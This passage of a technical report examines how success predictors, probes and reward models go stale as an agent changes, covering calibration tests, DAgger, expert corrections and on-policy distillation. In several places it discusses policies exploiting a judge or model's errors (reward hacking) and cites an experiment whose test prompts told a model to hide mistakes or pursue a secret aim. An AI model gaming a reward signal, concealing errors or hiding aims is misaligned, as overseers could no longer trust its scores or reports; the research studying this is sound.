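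The measurement justifies short simulations in principle, but it does not determine how long they should be. Janner and colleagues measured how the error changed with KL divergence, while the formula uses total variation, and they chose the lengths for their experiments separately. On a hopping robot, simulations that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, and simulations kept at 1 step retained much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step simulations, but the policy learned less well from them than from shorter ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

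Short simulations made learning much faster. On the four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic, the same learning method without a model, did after 3 million. On the hopping robot, soft actor-critic improved only slightly when given as many updates per real step as MBPO but no simulated data, so the extra computation did not explain the gain. On the same robot, the policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were closely correlated, so it had not learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

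This setting is easier than the company's for two reasons. MBPO regularly retrains its model on data from the improving policy, so the model never falls far behind the policy. The experiment's single policy also changed gradually during training, which is a smaller change than replacing the agent's underlying language model.

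## Testing a predictor on the changed agent

The theoretical limits on the error are so loose that the company has to measure how well its predictor works on version B. The direct test is to run B, label a fresh sample of the states it reaches, and compare the predictor's error there with its error on held-out data from A. Other signals need no labels, but each can miss a serious failure.

### Running the new agent and labelling a sample

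Suppose the predictor is right on 95% of A's held-out states, where "right" means that it gave the actual outcome a chance of more than one half. The company runs B once on each of 100 tasks, picks one turn at random from each run, and compares the prediction at that turn with the run's outcome. The checker supplies the outcomes, so the main cost is 3,000 turns of B's work, a tenth of the original collection. If the predictor is right in 85 of the 100 cases, the standard error is

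$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 points. The old figure is uncertain too. If A's 30,000 steps are worth about 760 independent examples, as estimated earlier, its standard error is 0.8 points. The fall of 10 points then has a standard error of about 3.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A fall to 90% would be much harder to establish, and the company would need about 300 runs to be similarly sure of it.

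These must be tasks that the predictor was not trained on. If the company rotated its split, it has five predictors, each trained without a different 40 of the 200 tasks, and can score each of B's runs with the predictor that was not trained on that run's task. Running 20 tasks five times each instead would raise the standard error to 4.8 points, assuming the same correlation of 0.2 as earlier between runs of the same task.

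Accuracy can also change just because B succeeds more often. A predictor that always forecasts failure is right 70% of the time on A, but only 40% of the time on an agent that solves 60% of its tasks. The company should therefore check calibration as well. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 70% of runs succeed from the states it gives a 70% chance of success. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a predictor can rank partial runs perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If B succeeded twice as often as A from every state, A's predictor could rank B's states correctly but give each one half its true chance of success.

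A common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions of similar size, finds the gap in each group between the average prediction and the actual success rate, and averages the gaps. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured the ECE of a judge model whose scores were the reward for training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. An answer key hidden from the judge gave the true result for all 25,600 answers in each training run. The judge's ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for another judge built on the same underlying model. The first judge's average score never exceeded the small model's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat during training. If the small model had been learning to exploit the judge, the scores would have risen faster than the accuracy.

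### Separating covariate shift from label change

A fall from 95% to 85% may have happened because B reached unfamiliar states or because familiar states now lead to different outcomes. The company can tell these causes apart by restoring saved states and changing which agent finishes the run. When B finishes from states that A reached, the predictor's inputs are unchanged, so any extra error comes from label change. When A finishes from states that B reached, any extra error comes from covariate shift.

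| Predictor's accuracy (invented) | A finishes the run | B finishes the run |
|---|---|---|
| States that A reached | 95% | 91% |
| States that B reached | 92% | 85% |

Ordinary runs supply the top-left and bottom-right figures. Each of the other two figures needs about 1,500 extra turns for 100 states, because a run has about 15 turns left on average. In this example, the label change lowers the figure by 4 points on A's states and 7 on B's, so there is no single correct way to divide the 10-point fall between the two causes. The estimates also need large samples, because even with 400 states in each cell, the 3-point difference in the left-hand column would be less than two standard errors.

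The result affects which data the company should buy. Relabelling A's states with B's continuations is enough if label change causes most of the error, but not if covariate shift does.

Some of the predictor's squared error is unavoidable, because even B's true chance of success does not determine how one run will end. If f is the prediction, q is B's chance of success from the state, and y is the outcome, then

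$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = (f-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term is the predictor's fault. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats q as a hidden quantity, which developers can only estimate from a limited number of continuations. But the company doesn't need a good estimate of q in every state. If B finishes twice from each state, with independent outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$, then

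$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y_1)(f-y_2)\big] = (f-q)^2$$

The average of this product over many states is an unbiased estimate of the avoidable error. In the earlier example of a bug found but not yet fixed, the avoidable error rises from 0 to 0.16 when B replaces A, which is twice the rise in the total squared error.

### Testing every predictor on every checkpoint

With several checkpoints, developers can train a predictor on each checkpoint's data and test every predictor on every checkpoint. The results form a grid, with a row for each training checkpoint and a column for each tested one. Comparing an old predictor with a fresh one in the same column shows staleness, because both are tested on the same agent. Scores along a row can also differ because some agents are harder to predict than others.

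Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, ran an early test of this kind, equivalent to one row of a grid. They took 90 policies for a simulated running robot, saved at various points in training. For each one, they trained a new value function, which estimates the total future reward after an action, on held-out data from a single older policy. The training target combines the recorded reward r with the network's own estimate for the action a′ that the later policy would take in the next state:

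$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\,\hat Q^\pi(s',a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

They then ran each policy from 1,000 recorded state-action pairs to find the true returns. The squared error tended to be higher for policies with a larger KL divergence from the older one, and it generally grew during training. This test was easier than the company's in one respect, because each value function was meant for the later policy from the start. The tested states also came from the old data. The errors still grew, which suggests old data can be inadequate even when developers know exactly which policy will replace the old one.

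In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tested predictors trained on earlier checkpoints of a language model on later ones. These predictors, called probes, estimate from the model's internal state whether it will answer a question correctly. One design is a small separate network that reads the model's hidden states from every layer. The other, based on LoRA, learns a small adjustment to the model's own weights. The table gives AUROC scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code for OLMo3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training.

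| Probe, and the training step of its checkpoint | Tested at 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,400,000 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network, 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.763 | 0.741 | 0.751 |
| Separate network, 800,000 | – | 0.789 | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| Separate network, 1,400,000 | – | – | 0.771 | 0.778 |
| LoRA, 200,000 | 0.674 | 0.613 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| LoRA, 800,000 | – | 0.676 | 0.643 | 0.627 |
| LoRA, 1,400,000 | – | – | 0.674 | 0.632 |

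By 800,000 steps, the oldest separate network had fallen behind, scoring 0.763 against 0.789 for a fresh probe. The top row doesn't reveal this, because the old network's own score did not drop between 200,000 and 800,000 steps. The LoRA probe deteriorated much more. Liu and colleagues explain that its adjustment fits one set of weights and becomes outdated as they change, whereas the hidden states change more smoothly. On a second model, Apertus-8B, the oldest separate network scored 0.743 on the final checkpoint, compared with 0.786 for a fresh one.

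Liu and colleagues call the link between hidden states and correctness an invariant property of the model's architecture. The grid does not support such a strong claim, because all the checkpoints of each model come from one training run. Every checkpoint also answered the same questions, so the probes were never tested on unfamiliar text. Questions that are hard for one checkpoint tend to stay hard for the next, so a probe can rank questions well by detecting the hard ones.

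Agents also reach new states. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained success predictors on runs from three models and tested each predictor on all three. The runs came from benchmarks of customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. The test tasks were new to the predictors, and each had both successful and failed runs, so a predictor could not tell these apart by recognising a hard task.

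| AUROC by training data | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-80B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.768 | 0.886 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.861 |

For every model tested, the predictor trained on that model's own runs did best. Predictors averaged 0.858 on models whose runs they were trained on and 0.795 on other models. Training on runs from two models raised the average on the third to 0.835. Gill and colleagues attribute this gain to the variety of models, since the tasks were the same, but adding a second model also adds more runs.

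The scores for unfamiliar models still depend on some new labels. For each test task, the predictor received four labelled successes and four labelled failures, and it classified a run by whether it was closer to the average of the successes or the average of the failures. The runs were also complete, so their outcomes no longer depended on what any agent would do next. The grid therefore measures covariate shift with almost no label change. The company's predictor has to handle both kinds of change, and the grid of Liu and colleagues mostly measures label change, with little covariate shift.

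An old predictor can remain useful even if it has become less accurate. *MASPRM* (2025) trained a step scorer on runs by Qwen2.5-1.5B agents, then used it without retraining to guide a search by Llama-3.2-3B agents. Answer accuracy was 8.7 to 13.0 points higher than when the search relied on the probabilities the agents assigned to their own text. These figures measure the whole system's performance, so they don't show how much worse the scorer became on the new agents.

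### Signals that need no labels

The easiest signal to compute is the KL divergence between the two policies. The company can estimate it by taking a sample of B's actions and averaging the log probability B gave each action minus the log probability A gives it in the same state. Error rose with divergence in both the MBPO experiments and those of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, but a relationship measured on a simulated robot doesn't provide a threshold for a repair agent.

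KL divergence does not distinguish important changes from trivial ones. Suppose A runs the tests before submitting in 50% of rollouts and B in 90%, and they behave identically on the other 29 turns. The divergence is 0.37 nats on the turn that matters, but only 0.012 per turn on average. As with total variation distance, rewording B's thoughts can raise the divergence far more without making the predictions worse.

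Another signal comes from training a classifier to tell A's states from B's. The company uses equal numbers of each, matches them by task and turn, and tests the classifier on new tasks. If it is right with probability a, the total variation distance between the two state distributions is at least

$$D \ge 2a - 1$$

An accuracy of 70% therefore means that the distributions differ by at least 0.4. An accuracy of 50% is less informative, because the classifier may be too weak to find a real difference. A strong classifier, on the other hand, can separate the two agents almost perfectly by a habit of phrasing that doesn't affect the predictor.

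Developers can also convert each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for texts of similar meaning, and measure the distance between the two agents' embeddings. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) used this method on software-repair agents, comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two of the SWE-smith students trained to imitate it, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. They chose 10 problems at random, collected 50 rollouts per model, and embedded the entire history at every turn as 4,096 numbers.

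At each turn, they repeatedly took groups of 10 embeddings from each model and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each group. They compared the groups by Fréchet distance, which in its usual form is

$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

where μ is a group's mean and Σ its covariance matrix, which describes how the embeddings spread around the mean. The distance between student and expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Between random subsets of the expert's own runs, it stayed very low. The students had therefore drifted from the expert even though they had trained on its runs, and the drift grew as the run went on.

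The size of the distance is less reliable than its direction. Ten embeddings can vary in at most nine independent directions, so they give a poor estimate of the spread in 4,096 dimensions. Part of the rise may also be automatic, because a difference that enters the history at turn 12 is still in the text at turn 40.

The embedding distance also doesn't tell us a predictor's error rate. Lauffer and colleagues did not test any predictor on these states. A predictor may work well on transcripts that look very different from its training data, such as those of an agent that explains itself at greater length, yet fail on transcripts that look almost the same, because changing "0 failed" to "1 failed" in a long test log could barely change the embedding. The experiment also compared students with their teacher, and two versions of one agent might differ much less.

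To check the predictor itself, the company scores the same state with an ensemble of separately trained predictors and treats a wide spread of answers as a warning. On entirely new tasks, it can use the five predictors from the rotated split. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking such disagreement, along with the distribution of scores and the share of outputs rejected. But predictors trained on the same agent's rollouts can all be wrong together. In the state where A succeeds 40% of the time and B 80%, all five would predict about 0.4, so the spread would give no warning of the error for B.

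Predicted scores can also shift too little when the agent changes. Liu and colleagues damaged the 800,000-step checkpoint of OLMo3-7B by adding random noise to its weights. At the higher noise level, its true average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, while the average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe still ranked the questions nearly as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.760 compared with 0.789.

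### When to test again and what to report

The company should repeat the fresh-label test whenever it retrains the agent or changes the temperature, prompt, tools or cap on turns. Between releases, it can use the label-free signals to decide when to run extra tests. It can reasonably run one when a signal is clearly higher than it is between two random samples of A's own runs, as in the comparison within the expert's runs. A low value is not a good reason to skip a test, because none of these signals can reliably detect label change.

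If the company also uses the predictor's scores to train the agent, it should label samples at intervals during training instead of waiting for the next release, because the agent's policy changes throughout training.

A useful test report lets readers see which agent the predictor learned from, which one it faced, and where it failed. With the invented figures, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
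|---|---|
| Policy versions | trained on A, tested on B, with the checkpoint, temperature and turn cap of each |
| Divergence | 0.012 nats per turn, averaged over B's states |
| Accuracy on A's states | 95%, standard error 0.8 points, 200 tasks |
| Accuracy on B's states | 85%, standard error 3.6 points, 100 tasks |
| Highest-scored states of B | predicted success 90%, actual success 70%, standard error 6.5 points, 50 runs |

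The company needs the last row because it will act on high scores, for example by submitting the attempt that the predictor rates highest. Choosing the highest score tends to select cases that the predictor overrates. A random sample of 100 states contains only about 10 from the top tenth, too few to measure this overrating, so the company should label extra high-scoring states and report the results for them separately.

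Training an agent on a predictor's scores makes this problem worse. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared the value function that guided a policy's training with one trained independently on separate data. They estimated the true values using three rollouts from each of 1,000 recorded pairs. The guiding function overestimated the policy's returns, but the independent one did not have the same bias. The squared error of both tended to grow as the policy changed. A second predictor that never influenced the agent is therefore a useful check on high scores, but it also needs testing against fresh outcomes.

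## Expert labels on the learner's own states

When a test shows that an imitation learner fails mainly in states missing from its training data, developers need labels for those states. More expert runs rarely supply them, because the expert seldom reaches those states. Developers can instead let the learner act, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in them. This reduces covariate shift without causing label change.

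### DAgger

In DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", Ross and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first student trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The student and the expert share control of new runs. At each step, the expert acts with probability β, and otherwise the student acts.
3. The expert labels every state in these runs with the action it would take, including the states where the student acted.
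4. The new examples join all the earlier ones.
5. A new student trains on the whole collection, and the process repeats from step 2.

After the last round, developers keep whichever student did best in validation.

Suppose a student repair agent edits the wrong file at turn 8, and the edit goes ahead. The expert labels turn 8 with the action it would have taken instead. At turn 9 the transcript contains the wrong edit, so the expert's label might be a command that undoes it. The expert's own runs would contain many examples like the turn 8 label but few like the turn 9 label.

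Expert control helps in the early rounds, when a poor student would visit many states that a better one will never see. Developers usually start β at 1 and then reduce it. In the simplest version, it drops to 0 after the first round. Even a little expert control considerably changes which states are visited over a long run. If β is 0.1, the student makes every decision in only 4% of 30-turn runs.

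### Why the errors stop compounding

Write $\ell_i(\pi)$ for policy π's average error on the states from round i. Suppose for simplicity that the student $\hat\pi_i$ acted alone in that round, so that $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is its error on its own states. Training on all the data so far amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best in the rounds already played. If the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), this strategy does almost as well on average as the best single policy chosen with hindsight:

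$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \le \epsilon_N + \gamma_N \qquad\text{where}\qquad \epsilon_N = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)$$

The gap $\gamma_N$ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds N grows. At least one of the students is no worse than their average, so its error on its own states is at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$. Substituting this for e′ in the linear formula given earlier yields DAgger's guarantee, which holds after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT:

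$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

The last term doesn't grow with the length of the run, so the quadratic growth is gone. As before, u is the most that one mistake can worsen the result of a run if the expert takes over afterwards. The formula assumes unlimited runs in each round. With a fixed number per round, the number of rounds the theorem requires grows with u²T².

The guarantee is only useful if $\epsilon_N$ is small, meaning that one policy can match the expert's answers across all the states collected. This is harder than matching the expert on the expert's own runs, because the collection includes states the learner reached by making mistakes. The expert must also be available to answer in any state. The theorem doesn't strictly cover language-model agents, because neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, unlike the linear models in the original experiments.

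### Driving, Super Mario and handwriting

In the racing game, the student was a linear controller that set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 × 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 steps. Training on more laps by the human player did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the student almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. SMILe, an earlier method whose final policy switches at random between the students from different rounds, fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

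For *Super Mario Bros.*, Ross and colleagues added 5,000 steps per round and measured how far Mario got in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. A student trained only on the planner's runs often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of getting past one from right beside it. DAgger's students reached those positions, received labels there and learned to get free.

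The best DAgger student, trained with β halved each round, travelled 3,030 units per stage on average, compared with 2,980 when β dropped straight to 0. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional expert control helped by freeing Mario from places where early students got stuck, which made the data more varied. Reducing β by only a tenth each round made learning much slower. On that schedule, the planner was still taking about 14% of the steps by round 20, and the student was still improving.

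The third test of DAgger was handwriting recognition. A classifier read words one letter at a time, and its input could include its guess for the previous letter. It read 82% of characters correctly without that guess. With it, accuracy was 83.6% if the classifier had trained with the correct previous letter as input, and 85.5% if it had trained with DAgger, which used the classifier's own guesses as input. DAgger thus more than doubled the gain from using the previous letter.

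### Handing a run over to an expert

DAgger labels single actions, but the tests for a software repair can only check a finished run. Lauffer and colleagues therefore changed the method so that the expert completes the run. The student starts, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The software rewrites the transcript in the expert's format and adds no note that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one example, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it and wrote and tested a patch.

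Lauffer and colleagues kept a run only if its final code passed all the tests. They also removed runs with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands, and they masked the student's turns. They call the result "on-policy expert corrections".

The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on 2,000 successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was also the expert that took over. The table shows how many SWE-bench Verified issues the student solved after further training.

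| Further training of the 32B student | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| The 40.0% recipe without masking | 31.8% |
| The 40.0% recipe without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

The fairest comparison is between a model trained on 3,000 expert runs and one trained on the mixture of 2,961 runs, which solved 4 percentage points more issues. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of issues alone. Testing both models on the same 500 issues makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the gain could still be partly luck. There would be no gain over the SWE-smith student's published score of 40.2%, but that student solved only 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

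The two ablations show how much training on a student's own turns can hurt performance. Without masking, the student learned to imitate its own mistakes along with the expert's corrections, and almost all of the gain disappeared. The runs removed by the repetition filter had all passed the tests and made up less than 4% of the total, but keeping them lowered the score by 3.6 points.

The smaller student had 7 billion parameters, and its expert was the 32-billion-parameter SWE-smith model. Corrections raised the student's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of issues, from 13.3% to 17%. Masking made no difference, but without the repetition filter the score fell to 11%, lower than before training. The best 7B model solved 20.8% of SWE-bench Verified, but it trained on many more runs than the SWE-smith model of the same size, which has a published score of 15.2%.

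Lauffer and colleagues also trained both students on successful runs that the students had completed alone. This did little for the 7B model and severely lowered the 32B model's score. By the earlier calculation for filtering by success, a policy that copies its own successful runs should improve. The repetition filter was already in place, so obvious loops can't explain the decline. Passing runs may contain other bad habits that the tests don't detect, and training on those runs would reinforce the habits.

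The best moment for the handover is unclear. With equal amounts of data, students trained on handovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of issues. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that later handovers help more, but these differences are smaller than the standard error, and none of the three students did much better than the untrained student.

### On-policy distillation

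A different approach keeps the student's text and has the teacher grade it. In on-policy distillation, the student completes a run alone, the teacher computes how probable it finds each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With $h_t$ for the history before turn t, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\right]$$

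Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05. The log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is −2.3, so training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the log is +0.47 and training makes the token more likely. In this simplest form, the teacher only scores tokens the student sampled, whereas a DAgger label can give the student an action it would never have sampled.

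According to *Pass the Baton* (2026), on-policy distillation is now standard in language model post-training. It provides a signal for every token, and the teacher only has to read the run, which takes less compute than writing new actions. But it requires the teacher's token probabilities, which are unavailable for many proprietary models. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the teacher may also predict tokens that the student's vocabulary lacks. DAgger, by contrast, needs only the text of the expert's action.

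A weak student causes a cold-start problem. Its first runs mostly fail, so the teacher mostly grades text in states where success is unlikely. One remedy is to have the teacher take some of the turns in these runs until the student can get further alone.

### Sharing control turn by turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on software repair. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acted, as in the original DAgger, and the teacher labelled every state. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code, and the students were Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each of the five rounds used new runs on 512 tasks. A run counted as training data if it ended with a valid patch, whether or not the patch worked.

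In another experiment, the student acts first and the teacher finishes the run. This closely resembles an expert correction, except that the teacher also labels the student's turns. The last two columns show the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
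| Imitating successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher share turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Students that shared turns with their teacher beat those trained with on-policy distillation by 3.9 points at the smaller model size and 3.6 at the larger. The comparison with imitation is less fair, because the imitators trained on 684 successful runs, while the other students used up to 2,560 runs. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of data, the 4B imitator's score on 100 of the issues peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while the student that shared turns reached 26%.

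Much of the improvement over the untrained 4B model came from learning to submit a patch. The untrained model did so in only 52% of its runs, compared with about 98% after imitation, distillation or shared turns. Because these three methods have similar submission rates, the differences between them must come mainly from patch quality.

The cold-start problem also appeared in these experiments. After about 3,000 training examples, the 4B student trained with shared turns solved 20% of the 100 issues, while the one trained with on-policy distillation solved 13%. Distillation later caught up with imitation but not with shared turns.

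To measure covariate shift, Li, Qiang and colleagues let each 4B student attempt 100 tasks and computed its KL divergence from the teacher on the states it reached. The imitator's average divergence per token fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. For the student trained with shared turns, it stayed near 0.10. One would expect such a rise when a student keeps fitting the teacher's states while its own states go uncorrected. But the rise is small, and the paper doesn't show that it caused the difference in scores.

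Their students also saw less of their own behaviour than the description suggests. The teacher took all the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the last three. At 60%, the student has a 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000, chance of making all of the first ten decisions. So almost no training run reached the states that the student would reach alone at turn 10 or later. The students mostly saw short lapses followed by the teacher's recovery, and this was enough to help. The version with long stretches of student control came closer to the student's own states but performed worse.

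### Experts in unfamiliar states

An expert that does well on its own runs can still give poor advice in states it would never reach. In *O$^2$PD* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 73.8% of problems from a mathematics benchmark, and its 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 85.8%. When the teacher continued from the student's partial answers, it solved fewer problems as those answers got longer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked decline when the student was heading for a wrong answer.

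Part of this decline would occur even with a perfect expert if the student's mistakes were irreversible, as when a repair agent deletes the only copy of a file. In mathematics, however, a solver can always discard a wrong line and start again. The decline therefore suggests that the teacher often fails to notice the student's error or continues from it anyway. Wrong answers tend to come from harder problems, which lowers the teacher's success rate but doesn't explain why that rate falls as the partial answer gets longer.

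Distillation on a student's own text can reinforce the student's mistakes. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a capable student that trained only on problems it currently failed. Once the student's text contains an error, the teacher predicts what would follow that error, so matching the teacher can strengthen the wrong line of reasoning. The student's divergence from the teacher fell during training, but so did its accuracy on new problems, so the training loss alone would have been misleading.

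*Pass the Baton* lists remedies that cut the student's runs short, have the teacher rewrite them, or alternate between teacher and student token by token. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead trains the teacher first, using reinforcement learning to make it better at reaching correct solutions from the student's partial answers.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, studied the problem on a household game, simulated science experiments and online shopping. They measured the teacher's perplexity on the student's tokens, which is high when the teacher gives the text low probability. Perplexity rose with every turn, and they took this as a sign that the teacher's guidance was becoming unreliable. But a good teacher should also give a bad action low probability, so high perplexity may just mean that the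 student is doing badly.

Li, Zheng and colleagues' remedy was more convincing than their diagnosis. The teacher took every turn at first, and its share of turns then fell smoothly to zero over the first 80% of training. This raised the average success rate on the three benchmarks from 11.3% with plain distillation to 15.0% for a 0.6-billion-parameter student, from 16.1% to 19.9% at 1.7 billion and from 21.1% to 25.4% at 4 billion. The teacher itself reached 27.7%. The gain was about four percentage points at every size, though the researchers emphasise that it was larger in relative terms for smaller students.

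Withdrawing the teacher was essential. With the teacher's share held constant at 25%, 50% or 75%, the 1.7-billion-parameter student had success rates of 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8%, no better than with plain distillation. The student probably never learned to work without help. This is hard to reconcile with the results on software repair, where the teacher's share never fell below 60%. But the losses differ, because in the software experiments the student always learned from the teacher's action, even on turns the student took itself. Nobody has tested whether withdrawing the teacher completely would have improved those results.

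### Robots

The clearest comparison with equal amounts of data comes from robotics. In *DreamVLA*, Park, Rasyad and colleagues (2026) trained a student policy to control a simulated humanoid robot from camera images. The expert was a separate policy that could read the simulator's exact state. Whenever the student failed, they reset the simulator to a random moment in the failed run and had the expert continue from there. If the expert succeeded in the time that remained, they added its part of the run to the training data.

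One student's training set started with 200 expert runs and grew by 200 successful corrections in each of three rounds. For comparison, another student trained on 800 expert runs. The table shows each student's success rate over 100 trials.

| Task | 200 expert runs | 800 expert runs | 200 expert runs and 600 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Open a drawer | 51% | 54% | 60% |
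| Press a button | 59% | 57% | 69% |
| Walk and pick up an object | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Four times as many expert runs made almost no difference, as with the extra laps in the racing game. On one task, corrections raised the student's success rate from zero to more than half. With 100 trials, the 6-point gain on the drawer could easily be chance, and the 12-point gain on the button is only fairly convincing. The student still succeeded only 18% of the time at walking and picking up the object, compared with 76% for the expert. Park and colleagues also warn that their expert can give unreliable or abrupt corrections in states the student reached, particularly when the task requires precision.

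In *RoboPrompt* (2026), a person steered a real robot whenever it needed help inserting bread, hanging a cup or pushing a ball, and the corrected runs became training data. The robot succeeded more often with each round, and it needed less steering or about as much as before. Each round also added data, so these results alone don't show that corrections work better than the same number of new demonstrations.

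### The cost of an expert

The methods use the expert's time differently. Suppose the company has a stronger model label 1,000 student runs of 30 turns. DAgger needs an answer for each of the 30,000 states. If the expert instead takes over at a random turn, it acts on about 15 turns per run, or 15,000 in total. When Lauffer and colleagues handed over runs on their main set of tasks, 62% passed the tests. At that rate, the company would keep about 9,300 labelled turns. Each would require about 1.6 expert answers, compared with 1 for DAgger, but every label would come from a run that passed.

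That success rate depends heavily on the tasks. Lauffer and colleagues chose tasks that Claude had already solved at least once. On another 2,476 tasks not selected this way, only 12% of the handed-over runs succeeded, which would raise the number of expert answers needed per labelled turn to about eight.

Human experts are even more expensive. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) has an operator correct a robot as it folds boxes and hangs jackets until there are 60 successful runs per task, then repeats this with the retrained robot. A company that often retrains its agent would need new corrections each time, because the old ones show how to recover from the old agent's mistakes.

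For the strongest agents, there may be no better model to provide the labels. The students in the two software studies had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and each learned from a clearly stronger model. Lauffer and colleagues suggest several substitutes for a stronger model: a person, a copy of the agent's model that is given hints about the solution, or the same model with more computing time, used for example to choose the best of several attempts. They tested none of these in their experiments, so it is uncertain how much an agent near the frontier would gain.

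### Off-policy examples that generalised better

In a 2026 experiment on honesty, published on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that a learner's own mistakes are not always the most useful training material. They trained GPT-4.1 on short conversations in which it answers a factual question, often wrongly, and then says whether the answer was false. The on-policy version used GPT-4.1's own wrong answers, and the off-policy version used wrong answers to the same questions that GPT-4.1 never gave in ten attempts at each.

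They then tested both models on unfamiliar tasks. In one, a prompt told the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. The off-policy model confessed to a mistake 48 percentage points more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right. For the on-policy model the difference was 5 points, no better than for the untrained model. In another task, the model played a tutor with a secret aim, such as obtaining the user's email address. The off-policy model almost always admitted the aim when asked, and the on-policy model admitted it much less often.

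But the off-policy model also lost accuracy. It was wrong on 48% of the questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, compared with 11% for the on-policy model. The post reports the original model's error rate on these questions as essentially zero in the introduction and 9% in the results. If the second figure is right, on-policy training barely reduced accuracy.

Chaurasia and colleagues could not explain the difference in honesty. GPT-4.1 may have believed its own mistakes, in which case it would not have learned to confess anything it knew to be false. But on-policy training worked equally badly with answers the model gave rarely and those it gave often. The results come from one model and mostly one random seed, so they need repeating.

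DAgger helps a student whose own actions lead it to new states within a task it has trained on. Chaurasia and colleagues instead moved the model to new tasks, and the on-policy version performed well on the original task. Their result is a reason to test a model on new tasks before assuming that on-policy data will help there. Masking the false answers from the loss, as Lauffer and colleagues masked the student's turns, might protect accuracy, but according to the post the honesty training works only if the model also trains on giving those answers.

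## Retraining reward models as the agent changes

If the company retrains A on new demonstrations, B will reach new states, but nothing steers it towards the ones the predictor overrates. Many repair tasks have no tests that could decide success, so the company might instead train B using the predictor's score for the finished transcript as the reward. Training would then steer B towards overrated states, because it reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the predictor scores too highly by mistake.

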